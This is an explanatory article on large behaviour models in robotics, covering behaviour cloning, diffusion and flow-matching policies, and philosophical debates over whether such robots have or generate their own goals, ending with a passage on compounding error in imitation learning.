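# Large behaviour models in robotics: can learned behaviour supply a robot's goals?

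## What is a large behaviour model, and how does it choose its movements?

A large behaviour model is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes in camera images, measurements of the robot's posture and usually an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs the next second or so of movement. Engineers record people steering robots through many different tasks, then adjust the network until its output resembles what those people did, so they do not write the rules that link input to output themselves. The approach suits jobs that are hard to describe in code, such as folding cloth or pouring liquid, and several companies and laboratories now build robots around it.

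A large behaviour model (LBM) is a policy learned from a large set of demonstrations covering many tasks. In robotics, a *policy* is the function that maps what the robot senses, and any instruction, to its next movements. Some policies are hand-written code, but an LBM is a learned network. A *demonstration* is a recorded example of someone doing a task, usually by steering the robot remotely. It includes the images, the robot's posture and the commands at each instant. Training a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations is called *behaviour cloning*. It uses no reward, and nobody states a goal in a form that the training procedure could check.

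The people in the recordings had goals. Someone who steers a robot arm to hang a mug on a rack wants the mug on the rack, and stops when it is there. The recording contains the images and the arm's movements, but not the person's goal. People disagree about whether a network that copies the movements also picks up a goal, and whether such a network could ever supply a robot with goals that no person gave it. The answers depend a good deal on the details of how the network works.

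### The term and its neighbours

The term goes back at least to Toyota Research Institute's *New Generative AI Technique Brings Researchers One Step Closer* (2023), a press release about the car maker's new way of teaching robots. The robots learned from a teacher's demonstrations "combined with a language description of the goal". They had learned more than 60 skills, each from new data but without new code. The laboratory presented this as a step towards its aim of building "Large Behavior Models", by analogy with the large language models behind chatbots, and set a target of 1,000 skills by the end of 2024.

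Two years later the laboratory had its own models, which it called large behaviour models. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as "visuomotor foundation models trained on large-scale multitask datasets containing action-level demonstrations". "Visuomotor" means that the network turns what the robot sees into movement. A foundation model is a network that engineers first train on broad data and then adapt to particular uses. "Action-level" means that the recordings include the commands to the robot, which an ordinary video of someone cooking does not.

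Barreiros and colleagues used a training set of about 1,695 hours, which gives an idea of what counted as large in 2025. Their laboratory recorded about 545 of these hours, covering 532 tasks in 64,262 demonstrations. Most of the demonstrations were on real two-armed robots, and the rest were in simulation or with handheld grippers that people used without a robot. The other 1,150 hours came from Open X-Embodiment, a public pool of robot recordings from many laboratories. Barreiros and colleagues concede on their project page that there is "not yet an internet worth of robot data", which is the obvious difference from language models.

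The category is loosely defined. Barreiros and colleagues' examples include Octo, an open-source model; Gemini Robotics, from Google DeepMind; and π0, from the company Physical Intelligence. But they also list a system that is hard to call large. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested it on six tasks with ten minutes' worth of demonstrations.

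Many current large behaviour models are also called vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is built on a network that has already learned from images and text, so its robot training starts with a network that can link words to pictures. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) started with PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and added 300 million more to produce movements. The Toyota model uses CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, only to convert the camera pictures and the instruction into lists of numbers. A separate network then produces the movements. Barreiros and colleagues distinguish this design from "larger VLAs" mainly because its language component is small, and they expect the larger models to respond better to instructions.

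"Robot foundation model" is the broadest of the labels. Black and colleagues use it as a synonym for a generalist robot policy. Barreiros and colleagues write of "LBM-style robot foundation models", which allows for other styles. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) call their successor to π0 a robotic foundation model in one paragraph and a VLA in another. In practice the labels refer to much the same machines. Toyota has since applied its own term to humanoid robots, through a joint project with the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Russ Tedrake, the Toyota Research Institute executive in charge, whose title is now senior vice president of Large Behavior Models, says the attraction is that people can add skills quickly by demonstrating them.

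### One cycle of operation

When the Toyota model controls two robot arms at a table, it receives up to six colour images at a time, two from fixed cameras and two from each wrist. It also receives the position and orientation of each hand, how far each gripper is open, and a one-sentence instruction. Readings from the previous time step are included too, which gives the model some indication of what is already moving. π0 takes two or three images, and uses the robot's joint angles instead of its hand positions.

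From this input the network computes an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future movements, all at once. Barreiros and colleagues use chunks of 16 steps, a tenth of a second apart. Each step holds 20 numbers, ten for each arm: three for the position of the hand, six for its orientation and one for the gripper. A chunk is therefore 320 numbers describing 1.6 seconds of movement. A conventional lower-level controller then works out which joint motions will bring the hands to these positions, and keeps the arms from colliding.

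The robot carries out the first eight steps, which take 0.8 seconds, and discards the other eight. The network then computes a new chunk from new images, and the cycle repeats. One complete attempt at a task is called a *rollout*. In the Toyota tests, a human operator decided when to end each rollout on a real robot, and simulated rollouts ended at a time limit.

It may seem wasteful to compute 16 steps and use eight. The practice comes from Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, whose method the Toyota models extend, and it is a compromise. While the robot carries out a chunk it does not consult the policy again, so if someone moves the cup during those 0.8 seconds the hand goes on towards the place where the cup was. Short execution makes the robot quicker to respond. Very short execution has a cost too, because each new chunk may follow a different plan from the last. Chi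 and colleagues varied the number of executed steps and found eight best for most of their tasks. π0 works on a finer scale, with chunks of 50 steps and up to 50 commands a second. (Zhao and colleagues, whose system also predicts chunks, were concerned as well with small errors that compound over time.)

### What training measures

In the basic procedure the robot does nothing during training. The procedure takes a moment from a demonstration, gives the network the images, posture and instruction of that moment, and compares the output with what the demonstrator did next. Ai and colleagues give the objective in its general form, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

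maximise over θ the average, over the data, of log π_θ(A | o, c)

Here o stands for the recent observations and c for the context, usually the instruction. A is the chunk of actions the demonstrator performed, and π_θ(A | o, c) is the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, assigns to that chunk. Behaviour cloning trains the policy only by adjusting θ to make the recorded actions more probable, whatever the size of the network.

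The formula has no term for whether the mug ended up on the rack. Whatever the demonstrator did counts as correct, including things the demonstrator did not mean to teach. Some of the Toyota recordings begin with the arms barely moving, because the operator made an error or the control software was still loading. A robot that stays still matches that part of the recording closely, although it accomplishes nothing. In simulation, policies trained on the unedited recordings had difficulty starting to move at all.

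In the simplest kind of policy, the network outputs a single action instead of representing the probability in the formula. Training penalises the squared distance between this action and the demonstrated one. Chi and colleagues describe learning from demonstration "in its simplest form" as this kind of regression. The method works only when there is one right thing to do.

Suppose that a post stands between the robot's hand and a cup. Half the demonstrators pass it on the left, which we can write as −1, and half on the right, +1. If the network outputs a single number a, its average penalty is

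½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

and this is smallest at a = 0, which is straight into the post. Committing to the right-hand side costs 2 on average, twice as much as the collision. No demonstrator ever drove into the post, and a million further demonstrations in the same proportions would not help, since their average would still be zero.

### Sampling a movement instead of averaging

The solution is to have the network produce samples that resemble the data, as image generators do. Such a policy, called a generative policy, goes left on about half its attempts and right on the other half, and almost never down the middle. Many VLAs do this by cutting each movement into discrete units and predicting them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Black and colleagues argue that this works poorly for fast and dexterous tasks, and they and the Toyota group instead represent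 movements as continuous numbers.

The Toyota method is diffusion. In training, the procedure takes a demonstrated chunk, adds random noise to it, and has the network predict the noise from the spoiled chunk together with the observations. The penalty is

‖ε − ε_θ(o, A + ε, k)‖²

where ε is the noise that the procedure added, ε_θ is the network's estimate of it, and k says how heavy the noise is. If the demonstrated movement is 1 and the noise is 0.2, the network receives 1.2 and should answer 0.2. To generate a movement, the robot's computer starts from pure noise and has the network estimate the noise in it. It subtracts a portion of that estimate, and repeats. After some number of rounds what remains is a plausible chunk. In the version of Chi and colleagues each round also adds a little fresh noise, while Barreiros and colleagues use a variant without it, so that for a given observation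 the starting noise alone fixes the result. Speed matters here, because the robot is waiting. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 rounds but needed only ten in operation, and so got a chunk in a tenth of a second on an ordinary graphics card.

π0 uses flow matching, which Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, treat as the more general framework, with diffusion as one way of filling it in. The network learns a velocity: given a point part of the way between noise and a real movement, it says in which direction to go and how fast. Let z be the noise, a the demonstrated movement, and s a number that runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all movement). This s has nothing to do with the robot's clock; the whole run from 0 to 1 takes place before the arm moves. The training pair is then

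point: (1 − s)·z + s·a  target velocity: a − z

With noise 0.2 and a demonstrated movement of 1 (pass on the right), the target velocity is 0.8. Halfway along, at s = 0.5, the point is 0.6. So the network receives the point 0.6 and the time 0.5, along with the images and the instruction, and training penalises the squared difference between its output and 0.8. (Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, noise minus movement. Their own rule for generating movements adds the velocity on the way from noise to movement, so it needs movement minus noise, as in Lipman and colleagues.)

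Training again minimises squared error, which produces an average, but this time the average does not cause a collision. The training procedure also produces pairs in which the demonstrator went left, and some of these pass through the same point. Noise of 2.2 with a target of −1 also gives 0.6 at the halfway mark, but with a velocity of −3.2. The network cannot match both velocities, so the best it can do is their weighted average. Under the usual bell-shaped noise, a draw near 2.2 is much rarer than a draw near 0.2, so the weights are about 8% and 92%, and the best velocity at that point is roughly 0.47. The movement therefore continues to the right, but more slowly.

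For a case as simple as this one the ideal velocity has an exact formula. Lipman and colleagues give the velocity towards a single target a, from a point x, as (a − x)/(1 − s). With two equally common targets at −1 and +1, the expected target takes the place of a:

v(x, s) = (m − x)/(1 − s), with m = tanh(s·x/(1 − s)²)

The quantity m is close to 0 while the point could still be heading either way, and close to +1 or −1 once only one direction is possible. The calculation below starts from noise of 0.2 and takes ten equal steps, the number Black and colleagues use for π0.

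| s | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

At first the point drifts towards zero, where the post is. Around the middle it turns, and it ends at exactly the movement that half the demonstrators made. Noise of −0.20 gives the mirror image and ends at −1. Positive and negative draws are equally likely, so the policy passes on each side half the time. Although every training pair defines a straight line, such models generate curved paths, which *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) attributes to this averaging over conflicting directions. A real policy does the same with hundreds of numbers at once, using a learned approximation instead of the formula.

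Robots often face the two-sided problem. Chi and colleagues studied it in a task called Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a mark and can often go round the block either way. Their diffusion policy approached from the left and right about equally often and kept to one side within each rollout. Two older methods favoured one side. A third, which chose each action separately, failed to settle on a side because one step could come from the left-hand plan and the next from the right-hand plan. Generating a whole chunk at once avoids some of this switching, since all the steps in the chunk belong to the same plan.

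Chi and colleagues report an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods across 15 tasks. The diffusion policy commanded positions while the earlier methods commanded velocities, so the improvement can't all be credited to sampling. Each method used the type of command that suited it best, and Chi and colleagues think that position commands reduce the build-up of errors. The Push-T observation is cleaner evidence for the effect of sampling.

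Faithful sampling also reproduces the flaws in the data. If a third of the recordings show clumsy work, a policy that reproduces the data perfectly will be clumsy a third of the time. Ai and colleagues train on recordings of very mixed quality, including failures and the robot's own earlier attempts, and they warn that careless training on such a mixture produces a model that "averages together different modes". They address this by adding information to the input, which is also how the model is given goals.

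### Where a goal enters

In the example of the post, random noise determined which side the robot took. Now suppose that each recording comes with a sentence, "pass on the left" or "pass on the right", and that the network receives this sentence along with the images. Every movement in the recordings marked "left" is −1, so the most probable movement given that sentence is −1, and the noise no longer matters. The instruction is another input to the network, like a camera image, and it narrows down which demonstrations the policy should resemble.

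The instruction "Put the kiwi in the centre of the table" works in the same way. A person reads it as a description of what the robot should bring about, but in training it is a label that occurred together with certain movements, and the procedure never checks it against the kiwi's final position. The label doesn't need a definite meaning either. Many of the recordings that the Toyota group took from Open X-Embodiment had no instruction, so Barreiros and colleagues gave them the text "do something useful". The same training objective applies to those recordings as to the others. The 2023 press release said that demonstrations came with a language description of the goal, which is accurate if "description" is read strictly, since training doesn't check whether the goal was reached.

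A goal can also be given as a picture instead of a sentence. Ai and colleagues give π0.7 a *subgoal image* for each camera, showing what the scene should look like a little later. Pictures can be more precise than sentences, since a picture of the hand on the fridge handle shows how to grip it, which "open the fridge door" leaves unspecified. Training examples are easy to make because the last frame of a recorded segment shows where that segment led. In operation, a separate network generates the images, so the subgoal is chosen before the policy starts. Chi and colleagues also allow for a goal input, which they would feed in through the same channel as the observations.

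In behaviour cloning, the goal image and the current image both go into the network, and training penalises departures from the demonstrated movement. No part of the calculation measures how far apart the two images are, whereas a thermostat measures the gap between the actual and set temperatures and acts on it. Some earlier planning systems were closer to the thermostat. They generated future states together with the actions and could fix the last state as the desired one. Chi and colleagues dropped the prediction of future states because it did not fit with predicting a short stretch of movement and then starting again, and because leaving it out makes the policy faster.

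The closest thing these systems have to a score for success is also an input. Ai and colleagues label each recording with its length, a quality mark from 1 to 5, and any segment in which the robot made a mistake. People assign the quality marks and note the mistakes after watching the recording. When running the robot, the researchers request a 5 and no mistakes. The policy has learned which movements go with a high mark, but it does not grade its own rollouts, and requesting a 5 does not guarantee a rollout of that quality.

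A network may learn more than its training objective specifies. Chi and colleagues consider a demonstrator that is itself a simple controller, correcting a fixed fraction of the remaining error at every step. If the error starts at 1 and the controller removes half of it each time, the demonstrated actions are −0.5, −0.25, −0.125 and so on. A policy that predicts only the next action needs the rule "minus half the error". A policy that predicts a whole chunk of actions must also account for the error halving after each one. Chi and colleagues conclude that a perfect clone has to learn implicitly how the task-relevant part of the world responds. What a network learns could include something that functions as a comparison between how things are and how they should be, but only because this helped to predict the demonstrator. The basic objective does not score outcomes or compare the present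 state with a desired one.

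## What kind of goal-setting is autonomy said to require?

Suppose a household robot runs on a large behaviour model. If the householder says "clear the table" and the robot carries the plates to the dishwasher, this is *goal-following*, which means acting to bring about an outcome that someone else has specified. If the householder leaves three jobs and the robot mops the floor first because the laundry is still wet, this is *goal selection*, which means choosing which of several available goals to pursue now. If the robot waters a wilting plant although nobody has ever mentioned plants to it, this is *goal generation*, provided that no person specified that outcome, even indirectly.

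The word "indirectly" is hard to interpret. To clear the table, the robot has to open the dishwasher. Nobody told it to do that, but opening the dishwasher is only a *subgoal*, an intermediate outcome pursued because it serves a further goal. Watering the plant may also be a subgoal. If the manufacturer gave the robot the standing goal of keeping the house in good order, and that includes keeping the plant healthy, then the robot has only found a way to achieve a goal it already had. The broader the goals people build in, the fewer are left for the robot to generate. Some disputes about whether a machine sets its own goals are actually about how broadly to describe the goals people gave it.

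### Autonomy as having goals of one's own

Early planning programs took a goal from a person, worked out the steps, carried them out and waited for another goal. Some planning researchers objected that a fully autonomous system could not work like this, because it would have to direct its own behaviour and set its own priorities. That called for an explanation of how goals arise while a system is running.

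*Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) reports that the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished automatic systems from autonomous ones. Steels held that an autonomous system must run automatically and also be able to form and adapt its behaviour while it operates. Most robots were only automatic, because their designers still controlled them. The household robot is hard to classify, because nobody wrote its rules but its training may well have ended before it reached the kitchen. Steels's distinction, as reported there, also concerns behaviour rather than goals, so a robot could keep improving how it stacks plates and still stack them only when someone asked.

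The computer scientists Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno define an object as anything with capabilities, an agent as an object with goals, and an autonomous agent as an agent that also has *motivations*. A motivation is a standing preference that gives rise to goals but is not itself a goal. Their example is greed, which describes no particular state of the world but may lead someone to form the goal of robbing a bank. Under these definitions, even a table that holds up a computer is an agent, because it serves the goal of the person who put the computer there. The table is not autonomous, because it has no motivations.

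Those who hold that autonomy requires an agent to produce its own goals give a regress argument. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must produce their own. This seems right, but it only shows that goals have to start somewhere. For a household robot, those goals can start with the householder, and the argument doesn't require the robot to produce goals as well.

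The details of their model are more modest than the phrase "self-generation of goals" suggests. Each motivation has a strength, which may be fixed or may vary with circumstances, and each autonomous agent has a stock of known goals. To generate goals, the agent retrieves from the stock the set that would do most for its motivations, and adds it to the goals it already has:

new goals = old goals ∪ G, where G is the set in the stock with the greatest motivational effect

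Luck and d'Inverno leave open how to calculate the effect. As a simple illustration, suppose it equals the strength of the motivation that the goal would relieve, and the robot pursues one goal at a time. The household robot has a motivation to keep the kitchen tidy, with a fixed strength of 0.6, and another to keep its battery charged, which grows as the battery drains. At midday the battery motivation is 0.2, so the robot chooses "clear the table" over "recharge". By evening it has risen to 0.9, and the robot chooses "recharge". The robot changed goals for an internal reason, without human intervention. But both goals were in the stock from the beginning, presumably because a programmer put them there. This is goal selection with an internal trigger, by the definitions above.

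Maes similarly describes autonomous agents in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* as trying to satisfy a set of goals or motivations that change over time. The closest Luck and d'Inverno come to describing a new goal is an observation from the philosopher Aaron Sloman that a subgoal is sometimes valued as an end after the reason for it has been lost. A robot that watered plants only to keep a house in order would acquire a goal in this way if it went on watering them after the house was empty and nobody wanted it in order, though this would also look much like a fault.

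The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi gives the most careful version of the view. He argues that autonomy is always autonomy from someone or something, and with respect to some goal. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), he separates executive autonomy, which concerns how an agent carries out a goal, from motivational autonomy, which concerns the goals themselves. The household robot may decide without help which plate to lift first but have no say in whether to clear the table. In a later lecture, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), he calls goal autonomy, where an agent has its own goals, the complete form. But he lists evolution, design, learning, other people's requests and reasoning about means as sources of goals, so a goal can come from one of these and still be the agent's own. A robot with built-in motives might be autonomous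 from the householder but not at all from the manufacturer.

Philosophers and computer scientists sometimes say that machines should be able to generate their own goals because this ability brings flexibility. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that humans and other natural agents form and revise their end goals as well as their plans, and that the more of an agent's responses are hard-wired, the less it can adapt when circumstances change. This is a reason to think goal generation is useful, but not by itself a reason to deny that a machine without it is autonomous.

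### Autonomy as working without help

Engineers mostly call a robot autonomous even if a person sets its goals. The international standard for robotics terms, ISO's *Robotics* (2021), defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". A draft revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), keeps the wording. The definition doesn't specify who intends the tasks, though a person normally does. A note adds that autonomy comes in degrees, which can be evaluated by the quality of decision-making and the independence from humans.

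ISO also includes some autonomy in its definition of a robot, and gives a remotely steered arm as an example of a device that doesn't qualify. By that definition, a machine is only a "robotic device" while an operator steers its arms to record a demonstration for a large behaviour model. It becomes a robot when the policy takes over the arms, even though the task and the person who wants it done haven't changed. If autonomy required goal generation, almost nothing now sold as a robot would meet ISO's definition.

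*Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) is more explicit about the goal. It defines an autonomous system as one that can "achieve a given goal" independently of human input while keeping to the rules that constrain it. An autonomous tractor, for example, tills the field and avoids the ditches. Unlike an automated machine, an autonomous system can cope with situations nobody anticipated. It should also be able to detect when its goal conflicts with its rules and fail gracefully. For the household robot, this might mean leaving a plate that a guest is still eating from.

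The engineering view is attractive because people can check it. They can count how often a human had to step in, compare two robots, and decide how closely to supervise each. Luck later conceded part of this. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe treat the ability to generate goals as all or nothing, but accept independence, which comes in degrees, as a useful practical approximation to it.

The ISO definition is too broad. A washing machine that weighs the load and adjusts the water performs its intended task from sensing, without human intervention, but hardly anyone thinks it is autonomous in an interesting sense. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports this complaint from philosophers, who reserve "autonomous" for beings that can prescribe the rules governing their own actions and call externally programmed machines automata. The paper itself treats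 the boundary as fluid. ISO's degrees of autonomy help a little, since a washing machine would score low on quality of decisions, but the distinction then depends on what makes a decision good, which the definition doesn't specify.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) takes an intermediate position, on which an agent may receive its high-level goal from a user and still count as autonomous, as long as it remains the primary decision-maker. Trading programs that rigidly execute a firm's strategy do not qualify. The household robot would qualify if it worked out for itself how to clear this particular table, but not if it played back a fixed routine.

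### People who pursue other people's goals

A hired cleaner clears the same table because the householder asked her to. She did not come up with the goal and has no interest of her own in the plates. If autonomy required generating the goal one acts on, she would not be autonomous at work, and neither would most people in paid jobs. Luck and colleagues avoid this result by allowing autonomous agents to adopt goals from others to further their own ends. One can also accept the result in part. According to a University of Queensland guide to the term, autonomy in the philosophical sense of self-government sets a very high bar, which even humans sometimes fail to meet.

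Castelfranchi's analysis of *goal adoption* shows what the cleaner has that the robot may lack. Adopting a goal, in his sense, means having it because you believe someone else has it. The cleaner wants the table clear because she believes the householder does, and she would stop if she learned he had changed his mind. She also has a motive of her own, such as her wages. Castelfranchi quotes Adam Smith on the butcher and the baker, who provide our dinner out of self-interest. The cleaner could also refuse. Castelfranchi lists goals "imposed/written from outside" separately because they involve no real choice.

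In the basic design of a large behaviour model, the instruction looks imposed because the policy has no step for accepting or declining it. An engineer could add one, such as a program that rejects any job that would drain the battery. A critic would reply that the engineer chose the standard for rejecting jobs. But the cleaner didn't choose her need to eat either, and Castelfranchi classes both evolved and designed motives as given goals. So the origin of a motive can't be the whole difference between her and the robot, and may not be part of it at all.

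van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, look to the individual's history instead. Philosophers often describe agents as systems that things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but it is not up to a Mars rover whether to explore. For van Lier and Muñoz-Gil the actions of an agent must relate back to what that individual has experienced and learned. The household robot does poorly by this standard, since most of the experience in its training data belongs to operators in other rooms, although the data for π0.7 also include robots' own earlier attempts. It is less clear how much learning would be enough. They describe laboratories that form hypotheses, run experiments to test them and use the results to form new ones, and still class these as merely self-driving because people prescribe what they end up doing.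 By that reasoning a cleaner with a strict employer is in some danger too.

The premise that autonomy requires goal generation is therefore too strong if it means that an autonomous agent must generate every goal it acts on. The case of the cleaner is consistent with a weaker premise, that an autonomous agent needs some goals or preferences against which it can weigh the goals that others offer. Whether an agent meets this weaker requirement depends partly on what counts as having a goal.

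### Attributing goals from behaviour

Daniel Dennett proposed that we attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it, which he called taking the *intentional stance*. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, builds on this idea, arguing that a system's behaviour justifies attributing goals to it when it moves towards certain states from many different situations and maintains them when something disturbs it. A table does nothing, so it has no goals. A pocket calculator does something, but saying that it is "trying to get the sum right" doesn't improve our predictions. By contrast, someone who assumes that a chess program is trying to capture the queen can often anticipate its next move without knowing any of its code. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) says that one could describe a thermostat in terms of goals and beliefs, but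 that there is no benefit in doing so because the device is so simple.

The best thing about this approach is that it treats machines as we already treat animals and each other. We conclude that the cleaner wants the table clear without inspecting her brain. The approach also doesn't make goals a matter of opinion, since Dung takes them to consist in objective patterns of behaviour.

Several goals can fit the same behaviour. If the household robot puts the mug on the rack every evening, "it is trying to get the mug onto the rack" predicts this well, but so does "it moves the way its demonstrators moved". Dung says that the best way to predict a large language model is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. By analogy, the goal that best fits a policy trained by behaviour cloning might be imitation, with no reference to the mug. A follower of Dennett has a good answer,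 which is to move the rack. The two descriptions then lead to different predictions, and one will be more accurate. But this means that observations in familiar conditions are little help in deciding which goal to attribute, so people have to test the robot in unfamiliar ones.

### Habits and outcomes

Psychologists who study animal learning had the same problem with rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or because it has a habit of pressing when it sees the lever. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment that separates the two, now called *outcome devaluation*. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters made some of the rats ill after they ate the pellets, so those rats learned to avoid them. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer delivered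 pellets, so they couldn't learn during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. The rats that had learned to avoid the pellets pressed less than the others. To do this, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are bad. In later work by Adams, rats with much more practice at the lever kept pressing even after they had learned to avoid the pellets.

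A little arithmetic shows why the test works. In *goal-directed control*, as Dung describes it following the philosopher Patrick Butlin, an animal or machine works out the value of an action from its likely outcomes:

value of pressing = probability that pressing yields a pellet × value of a pellet

If pressing the lever delivers a pellet with probability 0.5 and a pellet is worth 1, pressing is worth 0.5. When the pellet's value falls to 0, the value of pressing immediately falls to 0 too. In *habitual control*, the system has stored the number 0.5 for pressing, with no record of where it came from. That number changes only after new experience at the lever.

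Behaviour cloning has no reward to learn from, so it stores neither of these numbers, and it directly learns something closer to a habit than to a calculation. One could still run a version of the experiment in the kitchen. Suppose the robot always puts leftovers in the fridge, and a note on the door now says that the fridge is broken. A robot whose movements depend on the goal of keeping food cold should look for somewhere else to put the leftovers.

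The contrast is useful because it separates two kinds of system that look identical until the outcome changes. One difficulty is that if having a goal required goal-directed control, many animals might have none, and Dung says it is unclear how widespread such control is. He treats it as a high level of goal-directedness, with a minimal level that habits can satisfy. The other difficulty is specific to robots. The news that an outcome has lost its value usually reaches a robot as a new instruction, and a policy with demonstrations for both instructions could switch from one familiar routine to another. The change is informative only if it calls for a combination that nobody demonstrated.

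### States that guide action

Other philosophers define a goal as an internal state whose function is to guide action towards an outcome. In Castelfranchi's version, the agent represents an outcome, such as a clear table, compares it with the world, and acts only if the two don't match. He calls such systems goal-directed, and contrasts them with systems that are only *goal-oriented*, whose behaviour serves an end that they don't represent. A mousetrap is goal-oriented because it serves its user's purpose without containing any representation of a dead mouse.

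Fred Dretske and Butlin add conditions on the guiding state. For Dretske, a state gives an agent a reason of its own when learning has made that state control a movement because of what it indicates about the world. If a designer wired it in, the explanation of the behaviour has to refer to the designer. Butlin, as Dung reports him, argues that some learning systems already act for reasons, namely those that are trained on rewards, represent which states follow from which actions and how valuable those states are, and use this information to choose.

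The argument for looking inside the robot is that doing so explains behaviour the other accounts only describe. If a representation of the clear table drives the robot's movements, that explains why it copes with a chair in the way. The standard objection is that too many things satisfy this account. A thermostat's set temperature guides its action, and Castelfranchi describes goals as set-points. Dretske's requirement of learning rules out the thermostat, but a large behaviour model has learned a great deal, and the encoded instruction certainly affects its movements. The instruction might represent an outcome, or it might only select one of several existing patterns of movement, as railway points direct a train onto one of several tracks. Dung raises a different worry, that philosophers often mean more by acting for a reason, including the ability to reflect on the reason and reject it,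 which few people would expect of a robot clearing plates and perhaps not of a cat.

### Goals and self-maintenance

*Enactive* accounts start from living things. A cell dies unless it keeps taking in food and rebuilding itself, so some outcomes are good or bad for the cell itself, whatever an observer thinks of them. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) state three conditions for autonomous agency. The system must be the product of its own activity, it must generate its own norms or goals, and it must be the origin and sustained source of its interaction with its surroundings. They conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. They think it is too early to judge how well vision-language-action models in robots will succeed.

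The household robot would have trouble meeting the same conditions, because it did not build itself and nothing happens to it if the plates stay on the table. The strongest point in favour of the enactive view is that it explains why success should matter to the system and not only to the householder. *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?* (Steels, 1995) similarly ties intelligence to whether behaviour contributes to a system's self-maintenance. Steels also built small robots, partly out of Lego, that could recharge themselves by sliding into a charging station, according to his essay *The Origins of Intelligence in Artificial Systems* (1995). A robot that seeks its charger has a little at stake, but it still doesn't produce or repair its own parts, so an enactivist need not count it as autonomous.

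But people pursue many goals that do nothing for their survival, and some, such as a hunger strike, that threaten it. A defender can reply that such goals grow out of a life that has to maintain itself, but this makes the link between a particular goal and self-maintenance very loose. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil set aside the requirement of being alive to leave room for artificial agents. They add that single-celled organisms regulate themselves, yet seem to react in ways typical of their kind rather than as individuals. The third condition is also hard to measure. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) describes a bird that glides on air currents for most of a migration and moves a wing only at key moments. The air does nearly all the work, so it would be hard to identify the bird as the source of the journey through statistical analysis.

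### Five tests

These accounts differ on what a goal is, but most of them lead to experiments that one could run on a robot. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes such tests, which intervene on a system to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilises one. The five tests below draw on the accounts above. They leave out self-maintenance, so an enactivist could accept that a robot passed all five and still deny that it has goals. They also don't show where a goal came from, since a robot could pass all five while pursuing only what the householder asked for.

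1. The goal can be changed. In the same kitchen, with the same plates, the householder asks for them on the shelf instead of in the dishwasher, and the robot's movements change to suit. The result counts for more if no demonstration paired those plates with that shelf.

2. The robot finds new means. Someone blocks the usual route with a chair, and the robot reaches the dishwasher by a way that is not in its training data.

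3. The robot corrects errors. A fork slips from the gripper and the robot goes back for it, where a robot that was only repeating a movement would carry an empty gripper to the dishwasher. Demonstrators drop forks too, so a recovery that closely resembles a recorded one is weaker evidence.

4. Pursuit persists. The robot resumes after an interruption, keeps going through a long job, and stops when the table is clear. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* describes agency as the pursuit of goals over extended periods, and suggests that the hardest part to understand may be how competing objectives work together to produce behaviour.

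5. An internal state does the guiding. Researchers find activity in the network that corresponds to the outcome, alter it, and the robot acts for the altered outcome. Being able to read the outcome from the activity is not enough, because a network can carry information that has no effect on what the robot does.

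## Can a robot that learns by copying stay on course to a goal?

When a robot drops a fork, its training data may barely cover that situation. Good demonstrators seldom drop forks, so the data contain the fewest examples of moments when the robot most needs to correct itself.

### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a cloned policy is carrying a cup to a shelf and moves the hand a centimetre too low. The next camera image is unlike any in the recordings, because the demonstrators held the cup higher. The network still outputs a movement, but it wasn't trained on images like this one, so it is more likely to make another mistake. That mistake takes the hand even further from the positions in the recordings. Researchers call this *compounding error*. It is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of use and those in the training data. Here the policy's own movements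 cause the shift, even though the camera and the cup are the same as in training.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper. Let a task have T steps, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (complete failure). Let ε be the policy's probability of choosing a wrong action, averaged over the situations that the demonstrator would reach. Then

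cost of the copy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + εT²

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can be as high as 0.001 × 100² = 10. If the policy recovered at once from every mistake, the extra cost would be only 0.001 × 100 = 0.1.

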